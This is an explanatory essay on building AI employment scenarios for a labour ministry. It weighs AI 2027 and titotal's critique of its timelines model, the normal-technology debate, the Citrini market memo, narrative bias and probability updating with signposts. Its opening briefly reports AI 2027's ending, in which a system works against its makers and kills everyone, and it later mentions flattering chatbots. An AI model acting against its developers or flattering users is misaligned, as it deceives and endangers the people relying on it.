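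Later in 2027 a small committee has to decide whether to keep using a system that seems to be working against its makers. In one of the story's two endings, the committee keeps using the system and AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other the committee slows down and humanity survives. This is a proper branching point because a few people could decide either way and could not easily reverse the result.

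Judged by the five questions, AI 2027 explains laboratories in much more depth than offices. Its account of late 2026 gives employment one short paragraph, in which the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil and people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. That focus is sensible for a scenario about superintelligence. The ministry can therefore borrow S4's pace of progress from AI 2027, but has to work out for itself why an insurer would dismiss anyone.

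AI 2027 supports its story with five research supplements, including a timelines forecast (when AI could take over coding) and a takeoff forecast (how fast progress would go after that). It also draws on wargames and expert feedback. Trends in computing power and benchmark scores supply most of the dates up to the end of 2026, while wargames can suggest what trends can't, such as how a frightened government might act. AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster.

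### What the timelines model could support

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the code behind the timelines forecast. The author, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, concentrated on the start of the chain. The model estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

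One version extends METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, here with 80% reliability. It starts in 2025 at 15 minutes. The length doubles after 4.5 months, and in the "superexponential" case, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

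An endless series of doublings fits into less than four years, so the curve reaches infinity within that time wherever it starts. When a Reddit user cut the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal had several other objections:

- The model's "exponential" case also speeds up, because the authors apply a separate boost for AI's help with research.
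- When titotal ran that boost backwards, it implied that research was now about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had himself put the gain from AI at between 3% and 30%.
- The write-up describes fitting a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation never uses the curve. The forecasters entered their own dates instead.

To show how little the data could settle, titotal drew six curves, without endorsing any of them. Each arguably fits the data if there is a plausible reason to ignore some points. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

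Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical output, dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, and accepted that the research-engineering test might not belong in the model. But they disagreed that a forecaster should stick to what the data can establish. They argued that some important influences have not been measured, so forecasters have to fill the gaps with judgement, and that a flawed model is better than an unexplained guess. An updated version still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, with medians of 2029 and 2030.

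Two other responses fall between these positions. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but defends using such models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to a disagreement about how closely a model should match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes asks for too much.

The most useful exchange for scenario writers was about what would make AI progress speed up. Lifland defends the superexponential curve by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because a system that can do 100-year tasks has few skills left to learn. titotal pointed out that, on the model's middle estimates, AI would eventually go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, so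 something else would have to cause the improvement. A scenario writer can use a fitted curve to estimate how long a causal step takes, but still has to name the mechanism. Lifland's argument offers one, that fewer skills remain to be learned, though neither side had a way to measure it.

The critique weakens the rest of the chain less. If superhuman coders arrive in 2031 instead of 2027, they could still speed up research and start a race between governments. For a ministry planning to 2032, however, the four-year delay determines whether S4 happens within the planning period.

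### Why the laboratory and the office could move at different speeds

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a causal account in which change comes more slowly. It separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use). In slides about the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people building simple apps for themselves are early adopters.

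Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not safely let the cars learn from millions of crashes. Much of what firms know is in people's heads and not written down, so models cannot learn it from documents. Organisations also have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the whole factory around production lines.

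Narayanan and Kapoor expect most effects of AI to take decades too, even if research on AI methods speeds up enormously. They think many jobs will turn into specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. As evidence of slow uptake, they cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis-prediction software, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. A general-purpose system needs little installation. The adopters that matter most in AI 2027 are also the AI companies, followed by governments and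 armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products.

This reply is strong for AI companies and weaker for insurers. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision and still has a job. The ministry should count only firms that have reorganised their work so that software finishes the task. If it counted every firm whose staff use a chatbot, the second term of its formula would be far too high. The usage figures on both sides are from around 2024, and one counts people while the other counts hours. Neither is enough to predict how employers will use the much stronger systems of 2026.

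More recently, METR found that Anthropic's progress had very roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This supports the link from coding tools to faster research, but it does not yet show that the loop feeds itself, which would require each speed-up to bring the next one sooner. The OpenAI figures that Naam collected point to slower gains.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single decisive moment. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but expects the growth to be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. A doubling could be described as either gradual or steep.

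The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. AI could transform research inside a few companies while insurers spend years arguing about liability, roughly as happens in S2. The ministry's version is gloomier than Narayanan and Kapoor's because employers in S2 keep people to sign off cases but stop hiring.

### Rival theories in one set

A good set of scenarios should include rival causal theories, even where they lead to similar results. Four scenarios can have different outcomes and still share one causal theory, such as that software spreads as soon as it is good enough. Shell's first oil scenarios had the same flaw, since they all shared one assumption.

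The ministry could base S4 on the AI Futures Project's theory, with the speed of adoption depending on the outside claims processor and its first customer. S3 also ends with broad adoption, but officials could base it on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, with adoption happening faster than those two would expect. In S3, insurers redesign their claims departments one at a time, and each waits for a court ruling and for somebody to insure against the software's mistakes.

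These theories make different predictions about the years before 2032. If the first is right, adoption should jump within months of a better model's release. If the second is right, adoption should follow changes in law, insurance cover and office procedures, and new models should make little immediate difference. Officials can start checking these predictions in 2028, long before anyone knows the final number of jobs. If the theories differed only in how fast adoption rose, several years of data might fit both.

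### People who push back

Both accounts contain fairly little about people who object. (AI 2027 includes a 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026, but the race continues.) Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar complaint about scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the economy, culture and government little by little as AI takes over their roles.

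Jedlička focuses on two versions from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Both include feedback loops, but he finds that every loop makes the harm worse and that nobody notices what is happening and resists it successfully. He thinks history makes such a smooth decline unlikely, and adds social mechanisms that could send events in another direction.

| Mechanism | How it works | How it could redirect the path |
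|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe, as when a false rumour causes a bank run. | Workers blame AI for job cuts that had another cause, and demand limits on it. |
| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | People who lose out organise, and so do those whose living depends on AI. | Strikes restrict its use, or a pro-AI bloc defends it. |
| Path dependence and lock-in | Early choices become expensive to reverse. | One rule or standard sets the course for decades, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for railways. |
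| Divergence between political systems | Countries have different laws, welfare systems and controls on business. | AI spreads at several speeds, so there is no single global outcome. |
| Attachment and reactance | Some people bond with AI companions, and others resent AI that limits their freedom. | Users become a lobby for AI or a movement against it. |

He also proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause by expecting a technological one. If enough voters and officials believe that superintelligence is close, their reaction could change how companies develop AI, or stop them from developing it, before any such system exists. A prediction of superintelligence could then turn out false because people believed it. The reaction might also fail to stop the technology.

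The missing balancing loops are a weakness, and the ministry's first draft of S4 has it too. In that story, half the office workforce could lose its income while unions and opposition parties do nothing. The critique is less helpful on what resistance would achieve. Jedlička uses the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, as evidence that people resist, but he acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolt, and assumed, perhaps wrongly, that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

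His list also contains forces that pull in opposite directions, such as attachment, which can produce loyalty, and reactance, which can produce revolt, so a writer can use them to explain any ending. Jedlička says he has not turned the mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, and that somebody still has to specify when each one becomes decisive. The five questions are a start. For S4, officials would have to say which union acts first, what it can legally do, and whether it can do so before the processing contracts are signed.

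Even a careful list will miss things. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the prevalence of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some of the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users. The use of AI to manipulate elections, which many had thought imminent, has not materialised.

### Depth in another sense

What people do about job losses depends partly on what they think work is for. The futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah developed causal layered analysis for this kind of question and described it in the journal *Futures* in 1998. The method has four layers, and "deep" refers to how far an analyst looks beneath the usual description of a problem.

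The surface layer is events and the headlines about them, such as an insurer cutting 400 claims jobs. The second layer is systems, including price competition, liability law and the way the state pays for training. The third is worldview. For example, officials may take it for granted that a paid job is what gives an adult a place in society. The deepest layer is myths and metaphors, the images that make a worldview feel natural, such as the career as a ladder with junior posts as its first rung.

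Officials who picture working life as a ladder will see a displaced accountant as someone who has fallen off and needs help onto another one, so they offer retraining. If they pictured it as a series of seasons, they might consider paid breaks or a shorter working week, neither of which is among the ministry's three options. The method can also explain why a generous policy fails. For example, former accountants may refuse well-paid care work because they see it as a step down.

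The ministry can't use layered analysis to predict when anything will happen, because it doesn't include delays or thresholds. It is also hard to see what evidence would prove one of its metaphors wrong. Officials need a step-by-step causal explanation to choose signposts and judge whether help would arrive in time. Layered analysis is more useful earlier, when they are deciding what the problem is and which options to consider. They could spend an afternoon on the layers before writing the stories, then return to the layers if every option looks poor.

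### When to stop

How deep a causal explanation should go depends on the decision it informs. An official could keep asking "why?" forever. Insurers trust the software because it makes few mistakes, it makes few mistakes because of how a company trained it, and the training depended on what data the company could buy. At each link, officials can ask whether a different answer would change which option they prefer, and stop if it would not.

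Suppose the ministry decides that its colleges can cope if software displaces less than 10% of office hours, but that it needs wage insurance above that level. It has no reason to spend a month finding out whether the figure in one scenario is 5% or 7%. The feedback from competition is worth that time because including it raised the estimate from 9.6% to 14.4%, which is above the threshold. The difference between 14% and 29% doesn't affect this choice either, but it matters a great deal to the official who sets the size of the insurance fund, so she should continue the analysis after her colleagues have stopped.

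A scenario should therefore explain some causes in more depth than others. In S4 the ministry needs to know who pays when software wrongly refuses a claim, since that determines whether an outside company can take over the work in 18 months, but it doesn't need to know which laboratory built the model. Where the answer would change the decision but nobody can find it out, officials should write both versions and choose a signpost to tell them apart. Further detail takes time and may also do harm, because it tends to make a story feel more likely than it is.

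## What does a compelling story add, and when does it mislead?

An official at the ministry first writes up S2, the scenario with continued AI progress, limited adoption and little new work, in one sentence: "By 2032 software can handle most claims, but people still sign them off and office jobs are hard to find." The minister could accept all of that without learning what to do about it. The official's second attempt explains how the country gets there:

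> By 2028, software prepares most insurance claim decisions, and one insurer lets it refuse small claims without a human check. The software wrongly refuses a claim from a family whose house has flooded. The family sues, and in 2029 a court rules that an employee must approve every decision and answer for it. Insurers keep their claims handlers to approve decisions. But each check takes six minutes, while working through a claim used to take thirty, so finance directors stop replacing people who leave. About 12 in every 100 leave each year, and by 2032 a department of 100 is down to 68. Banks and payroll firms take the same legal advice and freeze hiring too. When a small broker closes, its clerks can't find another office hiring at their old pay.

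### What the table could not show

The ministry's table of scenarios describes only 2032. The passage puts events in order, so officials can see that they would have about three years between the ruling and the shrunken department. It also gives people motives. The family wants its money, and the finance director wants to save on salaries without paying anyone to leave.

Writing the passage also exposes a mistake. The insurer keeps 68 of its 100 handlers, but it needs only 20 if a check takes six minutes instead of thirty. The officials had chosen a hiring freeze for S2, so they change the ruling rather than add dismissals. An employee now has to read the whole file and phone the claimant before refusing anything, which brings the average check to 20 minutes. The insurer then needs about 67 handlers, and it gets close to that by 2032 just by not replacing handlers who leave.

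*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, October 2025) describes a similar discovery, which the group made while writing a scenario about how the US government should act. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would require verifying that both sides complied, and that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed which policies they wanted governments to start on first.

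The group recommends asking at each step what happens next, and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. Leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim, as a reader objected in the comments, but the group's rule allows for this as long as the writer gives the reason. For example, a writer can have the finance minister block a scheme because he dislikes the labour minister.

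A story is also easier to remember than a table. That helps a minister who has to explain S2 to the cabinet without notes, but she may remember the flooded family better than the 20 minutes.

### Absorbed readers

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied what happens when people become absorbed in a story. One story described a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl at a shopping mall. Across four experiments, readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer parts that seemed false. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

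Some of that link may run the other way, since people who already agree with a story may get lost in it more easily. The result about labels is still a problem for scenario writers, who tend to rely on an opening line saying they are not making a prediction.

### Linda and the invasion of Poland

The best-known evidence that detail misleads comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

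In an experiment closer to scenario work, they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

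Some psychologists think people misread the Linda question and take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. A similar misreading can't easily explain the Polish result, because each analyst saw only one version. The invasion seems to have raised the estimates because it gave a reason for the break in relations. Explaining why events happen makes a scenario useful, but it can also make the scenario seem more likely than it is.

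The revised S2 needs roughly six things to happen:

1. Software becomes good enough to prepare most decisions.
2. An insurer lets it refuse claims alone.
3. A court requires human approval.
4. Insurers keep handlers to give that approval.
5. They stop hiring.
6. Other employers follow.

Suppose each of the six steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Adding a seventh step at 80% lowers it to about 21%, even if the new step makes the story more convincing.

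S2's ending is more likely than this path to it, because other paths could lead there too. Parliament, rather than a court, could require the signature, or the companies that insure insurers could insist on it. If three independent routes led to the same ending, each with a 26% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 60%. The real routes all need good software, so they would not be independent and the true figure would be lower. Officials should still judge the likelihood of the ending separately from that of the path.

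### Easy to imagine

A detailed scenario can mislead its writers as well as its readers. The AI Futures Project warns that describing a future in painstaking detail makes it easier to imagine than futures nobody has written down, and that people rate easily imagined events as more likely. Psychologists call this tendency the simulation heuristic.

On the day before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, although they had learned nothing new about either candidate (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). An official who has spent three weeks on S4 has imagined it far more thoroughly than Carroll's subjects imagined the election, so perhaps someone else should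 judge how likely it is.

### What the AI Futures Project concedes

The group that wrote AI 2027 has an obvious interest in defending detailed stories, so the four drawbacks it admits are worth taking seriously.

Readers may argue about details that don't matter. A story follows one path, and writing that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability" would be awkward. As a result, readers can't tell which parts the writers are sure of or which the argument depends on. The group suggests footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, which help readers who open them. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy policymaker needs the main ideas on a separate page.

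Writers who work out most of a story in concrete detail may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks this is partly unavoidable and recommends outside reviewers, but claims that writing a scenario still removes more confusion than arguing in the abstract. That seems plausible, and the missing verification technology is an example, but one example from the people who wrote the scenario isn't enough to establish the claim.

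The group considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk. Anchoring means staying too close to a starting point, which in this case is the one future somebody has written out. Even a best guess about AI may be unlikely, so the group wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions. The ministry already has four scenarios, but they protect it from anchoring only if people use all of them.

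### Nine surprise attacks in ten

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, examines the use of fictional scenarios to predict how AI will affect national security. It warns that decision-makers who receive several scenarios often anchor on one. Frightening stories make this worse, because frightened people tend to treat a possible event as a probable one.

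Their best example comes from Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Kanwisher argues that planning for it made other disasters more likely, because weapons on hair-trigger alert are easier to launch by accident. We can't easily know how unlikely a surprise attack would have been without any preparation, but her point about accidents holds either way. A labour ministry could make a similar mistake by designing everything for S4's rapid dismissals. It might build a fast payment system for people who lose their jobs and have nothing for the young people in S2 who never find work.

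Montgomery and Nelson supply much of the reply themselves. They think that working through fictional scenarios deliberately is better than letting familiar stories shape people's judgement unnoticed. Officials who refuse to write scenarios still have a ghost scenario, which nobody checks for vividness or bias. Before September 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they found the plot highly unlikely. A scenario can also be useful without coming true. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a fictional smallpox attack, showed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash, both of which would matter in other epidemics.

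Their proposed remedy is harder to accept. They want scenario writers to make a "minimal rewrite of the future" and avoid major breaks in technological trends, including machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. But the AI systems that METR credited with 12-hour software tasks in February 2026 depend partly on training methods developed after the paper appeared. A writer who followed this rule in 2020 would probably have left such systems out.

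Their advice about organisations has held up better. They call it unrealistic to assume that anybody will adopt AI perfectly and completely, given how slowly armed forces buy and test equipment. S2 also depends on slow adoption, though by insurers rather than armed forces.

### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the story, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their October 2026 peak. Companies dismiss office workers and spend the savings on AI. Those workers then spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff too, while AI keeps improving. Citrini describes this reinforcing loop as having "no natural brake".

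The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1%. Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles* connected losses in technology, delivery and payment shares to Citrini's story. DoorDash and American Express, which do badly in the story, each fell more than 6.5%. A fund of software stocks lost 4.8%.

But Bloomberg also reported uncertainty about a new 15% tariff on imports. It linked the day's most dramatic fall, a 13% drop at IBM, to Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was careful about the cause, writing that the week's dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah* was less careful, including IBM's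 fall in its account of how markets reacted to the story, with no mention of Anthropic's announcement.

Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Oninvest that investors were already worried and that the essay brought their anxiety to a head. That fits the evidence fairly well. The story probably focused a general worry on particular companies, but one day's prices can't show how much of the fall it caused.

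Neither author seems to have treated the story as a forecast. Citrini wrote at the top that it was a scenario, not a prediction. Oninvest reports that van Geelen's own model portfolio was not designed for a financial crisis. Financial Express reports that his co-author, Alap Shah, expected AI to reduce white-collar employment by 5% over the next 18 months, a much milder outcome than the one in the memo. Shah also said the market's reaction was larger than they had expected.

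The memo's form made it hard to tell the story from the evidence. Citrini Research wrote fake Bloomberg headlines about real companies, including one about the software firm ServiceNow cutting 15% of its staff in October 2026. An invented friend loses a $180,000 job at Salesforce and ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Much of the argument depends on a claim that white-collar workers account for roughly 75% of discretionary consumer spending. The memo presents that figure in the same tone as the fake headlines, so readers have to look it up to find out whether it is real.

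The story was at least specific enough to argue with. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a rebuttal by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight relies partly on current data, which showed that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. These figures are evidence against the wave of layoffs that Citrini places in early 2026, but they provide little evidence about whether a crisis will follow in 2027 or 2028.

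Flight's better objections are about forces the memo leaves out that would limit the collapse. If firms tried to automate very quickly, they would need far more computing power, and its price could rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Automation should also lower prices, which would let consumers buy more. Profits would return to the economy as their owners spent, reinvested or paid tax on them. Demand would collapse as it does in the memo only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing.

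The headline on Lichtenberg's article overstates the result, though. The article also covers a milder possibility, the "Engels' pause". The economist Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who noted that British output per person rose in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated. Something similar could happen again without a crash. A trader might then stop worrying, but a labour ministry would still have to plan for years of low pay among former clerks.

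### Editing the ministry's four stories

The ministry's first drafts would probably mislead its minister in similar ways. S4 is 900 words long and opens with a mother of two who learns from an automated message that she has lost her job. S1, in which not much goes wrong, is only 80 words. The minister will remember S4 and may come to see it as the likely one.

Officials should give all four stories about the same length, perhaps 400 words, and the same amount of human detail. They could follow the same claims handler, aged 41 in 2027, through all of them. In S1 she takes a short course, finds that the software saves her an hour a day, and moves to the complaints team. Her life in S1 is less dramatic than in S4, but the story can be just as specific. If S4 is still more frightening, it should be because of what happens to her, not because it is written more vividly.

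The names need editing too, because somebody has called S3 "Renewal" and S4 "Collapse", which shapes readers' feelings before they know what happens. Names that describe each scenario's mechanism are safer. S1 could be "Assisted Clerks", S2 "Signature Required", S3 "New Occupations" and S4 "Outside Processors".

Then the officials should mark which details carry the argument, and what supports each one. For the revised S2, a note beside the story might look like this:

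| Detail in S2 | What supports it | If it were different |
|---|---|---|
| Software prepares most decisions by 2028. | METR's measurements of software tasks, which may not carry over to claims | The story would move closer to S1. |
| An employee must approve every decision. | an assumption, since a court could rule either way | Adoption could become broad, as in S3. |
| A claim takes 20 minutes instead of 30. | an invented figure, which officials could replace by timing real cases | A bigger saving would mean dismissals, and more claims on wage insurance. |
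| Other employers freeze hiring too. | an assumption based on the similar legal risk | Clerks could find work elsewhere, so waiting would be safer. |
| The case is about a flooded house. | pure invention | Nothing would change. |

The note takes an hour to write and addresses most of the first drawback that the AI Futures Project concedes. It also shows officials where to do more research, because anyone can improve the third row with a stopwatch.

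Evidence should also look different from invention. The officials could print the story on the left and its sources on the right, so that readers don't mistake a made-up ruling for a real one. They shouldn't invent results for a real insurer or headlines for a real newspaper, since people may pass those on without the rest of the story. A fictional company works just as well, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

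Finally, someone outside the team should read the four stories and, a few days later, say what she remembers and what she would do about it. If she mostly talks about flood insurance, the officials should replace the family's claim with a less memorable one.

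## Should scenarios carry probabilities, and how are they checked?

Once the minister has read all four stories, she will probably ask how likely each one is. Two of the best-known sets of AI scenarios include no estimates of likelihood. The Government Office for Science puts such estimates outside the scope of its report, and *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes its scenarios as "not predictive".

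### The climate scientists' quarrel

Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had recently published its emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider complained that policymakers can't judge how much to spend on avoiding the hottest futures unless they know how likely those futures are. He argued that if experts didn't provide probabilities, users would assign their own with less knowledge.

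Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists can estimate a probability by repeating an experiment, but this century will happen only once, and its emissions depend on what people choose to do. They feared that experts' guesses about those choices would be mistaken for measurements and hide the real uncertainty. Morgan and Keith were closer to Schneider's view in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), partly because detailed storylines make people overconfident.

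Readers who assign their own odds to scenarios can do it badly, as the five AI scenarios from the British Government Office for Science show. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two and takes off in one. A reader who treats all five as equally likely gives a slowdown a 40% chance only because the office wrote two slowdown scenarios. In its update, the office moved one scenario from continued progress to slowed progress, which alone would have raised that reader's estimate of a slowdown by 20 percentage points.

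The office has a good reason for giving no percentages, though. Its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and it expects the real future to mix them or move from one to another, so nobody could say what "30% for Slow Burn" included. But it also makes looser claims about likelihood, such as that AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030, and readers have to guess whether that means 60% or 95%.

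Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices also applies to the ministry. If officials give S4 a 10% chance, they are partly forecasting their own actions. The usual remedy is to state a condition, such as "if the ministry adopts none of its three options". Even professional forecasters forget to state one. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues noticed that their supplementary notes implied their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of the team had not made that allowance. They now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

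### A story and the class it stands for

Part of the disagreement disappears once people specify what the probability refers to. S2 as the official wrote it, with the flooded house, the 2029 ruling and a department that shrinks to 68 people, has almost no chance of coming true exactly, because every added detail lowers the chance. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario supplies specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if a particular one is unlikely.

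The class of futures that S2 stands for can have a sizeable probability. Officials need boundaries to define the class. They might call adoption limited if software closes fewer than half of insurance claims without a signature in 2032, and say there is little new work if fewer than half of displaced clerks find a job at similar pay. If they also set a boundary for AI progress, the ministry's 12 combinations cover every possible future without overlapping, so their probabilities must add up to 100%.

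Suppose officials assign 20% to S1, 30% to S2, 15% to S3 and 10% to S4. The remaining 25% covers the eight combinations that have no story, including the two they excluded as implausible. The minister should see that figure too, because it is the chance that none of her four scenarios will fit.

This doesn't show that anybody can estimate such numbers well. If one official gives S4 a 5% chance and another gives it 40%, the average hides their disagreement, which is the most important thing the minister could learn. Officials should give her the range and the reasons for it, along with the condition. For a date as distant as 2032, the range may be too wide to help, in which case forecasting something smaller makes more sense.

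### Forecasting the questions in between

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose a middle course. Planners first write scenarios, then look for questions whose answers would show which scenario the world is moving towards, and ask forecasters to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The questions resolve soon, so forecasters quickly learn how well they did.

One of CFG's nine parameters, for example, is whether AI agents can speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold. The nearest figure is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. Whether the speed-up from AI will reach threefold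 by the end of 2027 is therefore an open question, and people who disagree about AI would give it different odds.

A precise threshold prevents later arguments about whether a prediction came true. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls AI 2027 "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. Without a precise threshold for "meaningfully", both sides could claim to have been right if the speed-up from AI is still 1.7 at that point.

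Planners can also work backwards from the end of a story. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but regrets that the company made no intermediate ones, and describes what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be likely. For S4, the ministry could ask by what date an outside processor would need its first contract. Another useful format is to pair predictions, as *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does with an easier task that its author thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing within the year and a harder one at about 20%. With a pair, officials still learn something when progress is faster or slower than they expected.

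Questions about benchmark scores may not separate the rival views of AI, though their numbers and dates make them attractive to forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. It also notes that someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. The blog Second Thoughts originally claimed that the explosive and the more cautious views lead to the same predictions until very powerful systems exist. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean no earlier evidence could tell the views apart, and the blogger softened the claim to "do not diverge much". A labour ministry can test its scenarios more easily because they differ in what happens at insurers, which it can observe directly.

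### How a signpost moves the odds

The ministry's probabilities of 10% for S4 and 30% for S2 amount to odds of 1 to 3. Suppose officials choose a signpost, which is that outside firms handle at least a fifth of the country's insurance claims by the end of 2028. They think this has a probability of 0.8 if the world is heading for S4 and 0.2 if it is heading for S2. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the sign in S4 ÷ probability of the sign in S2)

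The sign is four times as probable in S4, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3. Leaving the other scenarios aside, S4's chance rises from 25% to 57%. People often forget that a sign's failure to appear is also evidence. If the end of 2028 passes without the sign, the ratio is 0.2:0.8 and the odds fall from 1:3 to 1:12, or about 8%.

| Sign by the end of 2028 | Probability in S4 | Probability in S2 | Odds of S4 to S2 if it appears |
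|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms handle a fifth of claims. | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 3 |
| A new model gets a record score on office tasks. | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 to 2 |
| Advertisements for junior posts fall by a quarter. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 3 |

In the last row, a fall in advertisements for junior posts would be evidence against S1, but it wouldn't help the officials tell whether S2 or S4 was coming, because employers stop hiring in both.

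The rule also helps people who start from different odds. If the chief economist starts at 1 to 3 and her deputy at even odds, the first sign takes them to 4 to 3 and 4 to 1. They still disagree about the odds, but they agree that the sign should multiply them by four. The rule also explains why the same news changes some minds more than others. A sign with a ratio of four moves someone at 90% to 97%, and someone at 25% to 57%. After METR's report, Zvi made only minor updates, and complained that many people were only now making updates they should have made months earlier.

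No one has counted real cases to get the values 0.8 and 0.2, so they may be wrong. If better estimates were 0.6 and 0.3, the odds would reach only 2 to 3, and S2 would still be more likely. Another problem arises when two signs have a common cause. If outside firms take over the claims and insurers then dismiss their handlers, an official who multiplies the odds by four for each sign counts much of the same evidence twice.

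### When a measure reaches its ceiling

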